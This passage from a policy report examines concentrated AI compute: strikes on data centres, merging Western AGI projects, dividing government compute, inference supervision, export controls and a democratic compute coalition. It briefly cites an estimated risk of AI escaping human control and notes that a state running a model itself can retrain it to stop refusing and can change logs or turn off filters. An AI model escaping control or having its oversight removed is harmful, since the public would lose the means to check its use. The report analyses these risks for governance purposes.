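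But a state would struggle to know when to act. Satellites can show a building and its power lines but not how good the models inside it are, and developers don't release all of their best models. A state might wait too long for proof, or bomb a harmless project on suspicion. Pimpale adds that attacks on data centres would probably start wars. If the victim had nuclear weapons, the attacker would be taking a huge risk to prevent an uncertain danger.

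*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a more basic objection to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers can both survive by waiting, because each can retaliate if the other attacks. In the paper's model of a race to build AI as capable as people, whoever finishes second is completely dominated and can't retaliate, so waiting brings no safety and each side has a reason to race.

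That conclusion assumes that the winner's AI can overcome the loser's nuclear weapons. Stefanick and Sanchez doubt this in the case of submarines. If they are right, a country that came second could still protect its independence and would have less reason to attack a data centre. It would have much more reason to attack if its leaders came to believe, even wrongly, that their submarines were no longer safe.

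## Ways to limit concentrated compute and their costs

Concentrated compute is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it is easier to guard, inspect and switch off than compute spread over thousands of owners, so dispersing it gives up some of that control. Limits on governments are especially hard to enforce because the state would have to enforce them on itself.

### The case for concentration

A few companies run most of the large data centres, and the buildings are easy to find. Kryś and colleagues point out that this gives regulators a convenient place to intervene. Even an open-weight model needs specialised chips to run at scale, so officials who discovered a dangerous use could cut off access to the hardware. If people ran the model over a network with no central operator, nobody might be able to shut it down.

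Having fewer owners may also reduce the risk that a model is stolen. Suppose each of five AI companies independently has a 10% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. After a theft, dangerous abilities could spread to anyone the thief chose.

The other concern is competition, because a company that fears a rival will finish first has a reason to skip safety tests. A single project with no close rival could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

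### One Western project or several

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. They compare one merged project with separate ones on racing, security and concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could slow that race too. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead over China and give the United States time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large American project might become bureaucratic and slow. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

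Davidson and Hadshar are similarly unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. In the example above, the single project would lose its advantage if those attacks raised its risk of theft from 10% to 41%.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and no Western competition forcing it to sell its best systems to the public. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

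A single project could have internal checks. For example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such checks would be strong enough, because a very powerful project could ignore them.

They conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but stress that they could easily be wrong. They put the risk of AI escaping human control at under 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might prefer a single project that could slow down.

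Compute figures partly support their conclusion. The five American developers with the most compute were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. At the rate implied by AISI's hacking tests, multiplying the budget by 3.5 allows tasks about 2.3 times as long. A merger would therefore extend what the largest company could already do by a useful but limited amount, while removing every domestic rival able to check it.

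### Dividing a government's compute

A constitution can divide compute between the branches of the state, just as it divides other powers. The legislature, the courts and an independent auditor would each control part of the hardware. Legislators could use their share to test an agency's claims, and courts could use theirs to handle a surge in appeals.

Because of diminishing returns, this division would reduce the executive's capabilities fairly little. At AISI's rate, if the executive gave up 30% of its chips, the longest tasks it could do would be about a fifth shorter. If the other branches combined their 30%, they could do tasks more than half as long as the executive's. But the executive would have less capacity for large amounts of routine work and might need the other chips back in an emergency.

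Auditors could check a sample of the executive's work. Suppose the executive logs every job it runs and one job in a thousand is illegal. An auditor who examines 3,000 random jobs has a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal job.

This fails if officials leave the illegal jobs out of the log. The auditor could compare the log with the total time the chips were running, but could account for 99% of that time and still miss a programme that reads everyone's messages. Renting 1% of the 195,000 chips in the opening case costs about $45 million a year. A cheap model could read the messages of all 100 million people for about $37 million, at the half price OpenAI charges for work that can wait.

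The division also has to be physical, because if the executive's staff run the data centre that holds every branch's chips, they can cut off the auditor's access. Inference works well on separate sites, so each branch could have its own data centre. No country is known to divide its AI hardware this way.

### Public reporting of large government runs

A law could require agencies to report how much compute they used and for what purpose. An audit office would check the reports, and legislators could cut the budget of an agency that lied.

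Current reporting is much more limited. A 2020 US executive order requires most civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, but not the compute involved, and it excludes defence and intelligence. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (2026) describes a proposed programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The programme could reveal faults in the department's systems, but it would not provide a public account of what they do.

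The size of run that triggers a report is hard to choose. With a threshold of $10,000, a $5 billion inference budget could generate 500,000 reports. With a threshold of $1 million, the $100,000 attack on HAWK would go unreported, and an agency could split a larger project into pieces to stay below the threshold.

Mass surveillance may not involve a single large run. Reading one person's 20,000 tokens for one day costs a fifth of a cent. The total is large only when someone adds up all the jobs that serve the same purpose, and the agency itself would describe what each job is for.

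Agencies can have a real need for secrecy, though they can also use it as an excuse not to disclose their spending. If an agency published that it had spent $50 million on breaking a particular cipher, the target would stop using that cipher. The agency could instead report privately to a legislative committee or publish after several years, but fewer people would then be able to object in time.

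### Why training thresholds miss large inference budgets

AI laws that use compute thresholds mostly count the compute used in training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while President Biden's revoked order and a 2025 California law both set it at 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none creates a duty that depends on inference.

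Marin's 535-billion-parameter model shows how much this leaves out. Its planned training takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Suppose a government used the finished model to read 20,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and performs about two operations with each one, so a year of reading would take:

7.3 × 10^14 tokens × 2 × 2.3 × 10^10 parameters ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 operations

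That is about twelve times the computation used to train the model and more than three times the EU threshold. But none of it counts toward the threshold, which covers only the computation a developer uses to make the model.

Fixed thresholds also miss models that make up for less training with extra inference. Better training methods weaken the thresholds further. Ansari reports that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year on the most demanding tests. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in three years with less than 4 × 10^23.

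Training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine first, since more training compute improves results at any inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla studied a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Lower thresholds would cover more new models, but they wouldn't measure how much anyone used existing models.

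### Why inference is harder to supervise

A large training run is one job that can last for months, usually on thousands of closely connected chips. Developers can already divide training between cloud providers to stay below a threshold, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Inference is easier to divide because it consists of separate requests that don't need to exchange data. A government could spread these requests over many sites and cloud companies so that no company saw more than a small part.

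Even a supervisor who could see every request would struggle to identify the harmful ones. A request to summarise a message looks much the same whether it comes from the person who received the message or from the secret police. To tell these requests apart, the supervisor would have to know whose message it is and why someone wants the summary. Ansari compares this kind of checking to communications surveillance. A strict system for preventing abuse of inference could therefore expose everyone's private use of AI to the state.

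Many countries may still have to try to regulate how models are used. Ansari notes that countries without large training centres have little influence over how developers make models, so rules about use are often the only ones they can enforce.

### What is feasible now

Ansari identifies 20 ways to govern inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that records are true, and seven enforce limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon already use some of the technology for fifteen of them commercially, such as token counts, customer accounts, request logs, output filters and usage limits. Two more could be ready in two or three years. Another two, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, measuring the power used by each request, is still speculative.

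Most of these tools exist to control customers. Ansari also rates them against deployers, meaning whoever runs the model and serves its answers.

| Who has to be controlled | Adequate methods, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A state that uses someone else's service | 3 |
| A state that runs the model itself | 0 |

Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 methods are inadequate and three give partial protection. One of the three runs the model in a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program is running. Another adds digital signatures to the record of an agent's actions, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Both fail if the state obtains the secret keys.

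The third way is to limit how much compute a customer can use. Ansari rates this as partly effective because even a state with its own hardware would need a commercial platform to reach a very large scale. That reasoning doesn't apply to a government that already has 195,000 chips.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the methods were, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. Still, the main result is easy to believe, since a government that operates the machines can usually change the logs and turn off the filters. Technical supervision is therefore much more promising when a government rents its compute than when it owns it.

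### Legal limits on use

The law can forbid a use of AI even if it takes little compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. But the act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, for which a government might most want a large secret pool of compute.

Courts can enforce such limits only if someone brings them a case, and secrecy can delay that for years. In 2006 a secret American court that approves national security surveillance began allowing the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of this only in 2013, through a leak by Edward Snowden that made a successful legal challenge possible. In 2015, nine years after the secret court's first approval, a federal appeals court ruled that the collection was illegal, and Congress voted to end it.

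Limits on use let the government keep the chips, so a new leader could repeal the law or ignore it. They also have a drawback when the government is honest, because a broad ban on searching private data would prevent some searches that could stop an attack.

### Terms set by suppliers

A supplier can use a contract to limit what a government does with its models or chips. It can enforce the limits more easily if it runs the model on its own machines, because it can see how the government uses the service and suspend access. Microsoft, for example, suspended some services used by an Israeli intelligence unit.

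Standard rate limits are already an obstacle to mass surveillance. According to Ansari, the highest limit Anthropic published for standard customers in May 2026 was 10 million input tokens a minute. Reading the messages of 100 million people would take about 1.4 billion tokens a minute, or about 140 times that limit. A government would need a special agreement, which would give the company a chance to ask about the government's plans.

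The supplier may see very little after that. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, but it lets approved customers opt out. A government that runs the model on its own machines can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Retraining does not remove filters outside the model, but those filters stay in place only where the supplier still controls them.

A government can also switch to a more willing supplier or an open-weight model, and it can punish a company that insists on its own terms, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. It's also not clear that companies should set these limits. If the head of an AI company decides which lawful military operations may use its models, voters can't remove that person the way they can remove a government.

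### Guaranteed public access

A state could give others enough compute to check the government, instead of shrinking the government's own pool. A public agency could own the chips or buy time on companies' chips, then allocate the compute to universities, newspapers, charities and individuals.

The benefit depends heavily on how the agency divides the compute. A tenth of the pool in the opening case is 19,500 chips, which would cost about $450 million a year to rent. Split equally among 100 million people, that is $4.50 each per year, too little to change anyone's position. If the agency split the chips equally among 1,000 organisations, each would have 19 or 20, enough to run two copies of a 500-gigabyte model all year. But whoever chose the organisations would have considerable power, and a government could favour its friends.

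Existing public computing schemes mainly serve research. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time and other resources, and California's 2025 law set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. These schemes depend on yearly budgets, so a government could cut them if their users became troublesome. A legal right to a fixed share of computing power would be harder to remove, provided the courts could enforce it.

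Public access also makes misuse by private groups more likely. The agency could refuse suspicious applicants, but it would then have to inspect what people did with their share.

### Joint ownership by several states

Several countries could jointly own a large pool of compute and require a vote before any of them used all of it. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes joint development by mid-sized states that probably couldn't build the most advanced AI alone. *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends a cheaper approach, in which smaller states pool enough compute to make their dependence on others reversible, without trying to produce everything themselves.

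The EU and its partner countries already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. It helped pay for JUPITER in Germany, and the partners divide the computing time. But JUPITER has only 24,000 chips, about an eighth as many as the pool in the opening case.

The country that hosts a shared data centre could seize it in a crisis. This is hard to prevent if the centre is built to train large models, because training works best in one place. Inference is easy to divide, so a shared inference pool can be split among the member countries, and no member could then seize all of it. However, being easy to divide also makes inference hard to supervise.

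Joint ownership is slow, however, and members with different aims may block each other's projects. They may still need American chips. If the members agree to misuse the pool, a vote among them does not protect their citizens.

### Export controls

The US Commerce Department enforces export controls by requiring suppliers to obtain a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that suppliers already needed one to export advanced chips to about 40 countries before a November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule makes an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

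The BIS limit on renting chips abroad applies to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also covers chips that suppliers have already delivered. A foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts giving such a company more than the limit allows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

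Unlike the training thresholds, this rule is based on the speed of the chips a customer can use, so it covers most inference. But a customer just below the limit of about 760 H100s could complete a project the size of the HAWK attack every two or three days. A customer could also use several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. Data centres that share work count as one, but inference jobs can run separately.

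American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that smuggling and uneven enforcement by allies also weaken export controls. In the longer run, controls may encourage competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman describes how a 1998 law, which he voted for, put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by selling satellites without American parts. He warns that the same could happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

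Huawei is growing fast but still small by comparison. Even if each of its chips matched an H100, half a year's shipments would be less than a third of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone. The satellite example is a reason to expect controls to weaken over time, but China still has a serious shortage of compute.

Export controls reduce the compute the Chinese government could use and leave a larger share of the world's chips under American jurisdiction, so they don't make compute less concentrated overall. People who mainly fear a Chinese lead may welcome this shift, but the controls don't protect Americans from their own government.

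Congress may soon add three more controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes them:

- The Chip Security Act would try to stop smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren says every exported chip should carry a tag that shows which country it goes to, but the chip industry warns that the technology may not work.
- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.
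- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports.

The AI Overwatch Act is a modest example of dividing power over compute between branches of government. As introduced, it would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Congress would have to do so by joint resolution, which the president could veto.

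### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *The Compute Coalition*, a plan by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy to keep most AI compute in democracies. They argue that the United States can't build enough data centres alone, because it is short of electrical capacity and many voters oppose data centres. They want a loose network of democracies that would make it easier to invest in one another's data centres, secure supplies of minerals and agree on common safety tests. They also suggest giving members better access to advanced chips.

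Their advice to individual countries comes from a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. It adds up costs, taxes and income over twelve years, with future income discounted by about 6% a year. The model assumes a large technology company pays in cash and fills the centre with Nvidia GB200 chips. It averages two cases, one where the company uses gas generators until it gets a grid connection and one where it waits for the grid.

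| Change to a US data centre worth about $10 billion | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and grid connections instead of subsidies. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. The EU had not started building any of its planned AI gigafactories more than a year after announcing them.

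The income figures are the least certain part of the model. It assumes a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour, or about $4.35 per H100-equivalent. That is 65% more than the $2.64 estimated from OpenAI's spending, and a lower price would make delays less costly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the differences between countries depend mainly on costs and delays, so the case for speed probably still holds. But the model measures a data centre's value to its owner, not the power it gives the host country.

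The coalition would disperse power among its members but not across the whole world. The United States has received about 72% of recent AI compute, and Europe has received about 5%. If 15 percentage points moved from the United States to Europe, the American share would fall to 57% and Europe's would rise to 20%, but their combined share would still be 77%. Countries outside the coalition would be no better off, and members' preferential access to chips could leave those countries with less.

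Allies in the coalition would gain some power, but control over the data centres would spread less widely than the buildings themselves. A host country can tax and inspect a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare compute to oil and argue that a country with even a few percent of the world's supply could hurt others by threatening to switch it off. But they acknowledge that an American company's data centre abroad remains largely foreign-operated from the host's perspective. The November export rule shows that Washington can also restrict how foreign data centres use American chips after delivery.

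The plan also relies on its members remaining democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that AI could free authoritarian rulers from depending on workers and soldiers, but an elected leader who wanted to stay in power could use it the same way. They leave common standards for military and intelligence use to later negotiations, so the coalition might build the compute before agreeing on how governments may use it.

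### What is law at the end of 2026

Most binding rules apply to companies that develop AI or to foreigners who want American chips. No country is known to limit the total compute its own government may direct.

The three export bills are close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but has yet to vote on this one. Two other measures are less advanced. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to chips. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal, would set minimum federal safeguards for advanced models.

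| Measure | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing compute among branches | No known example | No known bill |
| Reporting on government AI | US lists of civilian uses, without compute | Tracking of AI incidents in the US Defense Department |
| Limits on use | EU bans on some uses, with a national security exemption | Common democratic standards for military and intelligence use |
| Training thresholds | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | An international ban above 10^24 |
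| Supervision of inference | Mostly companies' own logs and limits | Ansari's stronger methods of verification |
| Suppliers' terms | Individual contracts, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon | None that would bind all suppliers |
| Public access | US research pilot | CalCompute |
| Joint ownership | EuroHPC | Joint AI development by mid-sized states |
| Export controls | US chip licences and the November 2026 rule on rentals | Three bills in the defence package, Remote Access Security Act |
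| Coalition of democracies | Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains | Carnegie's broader coalition |
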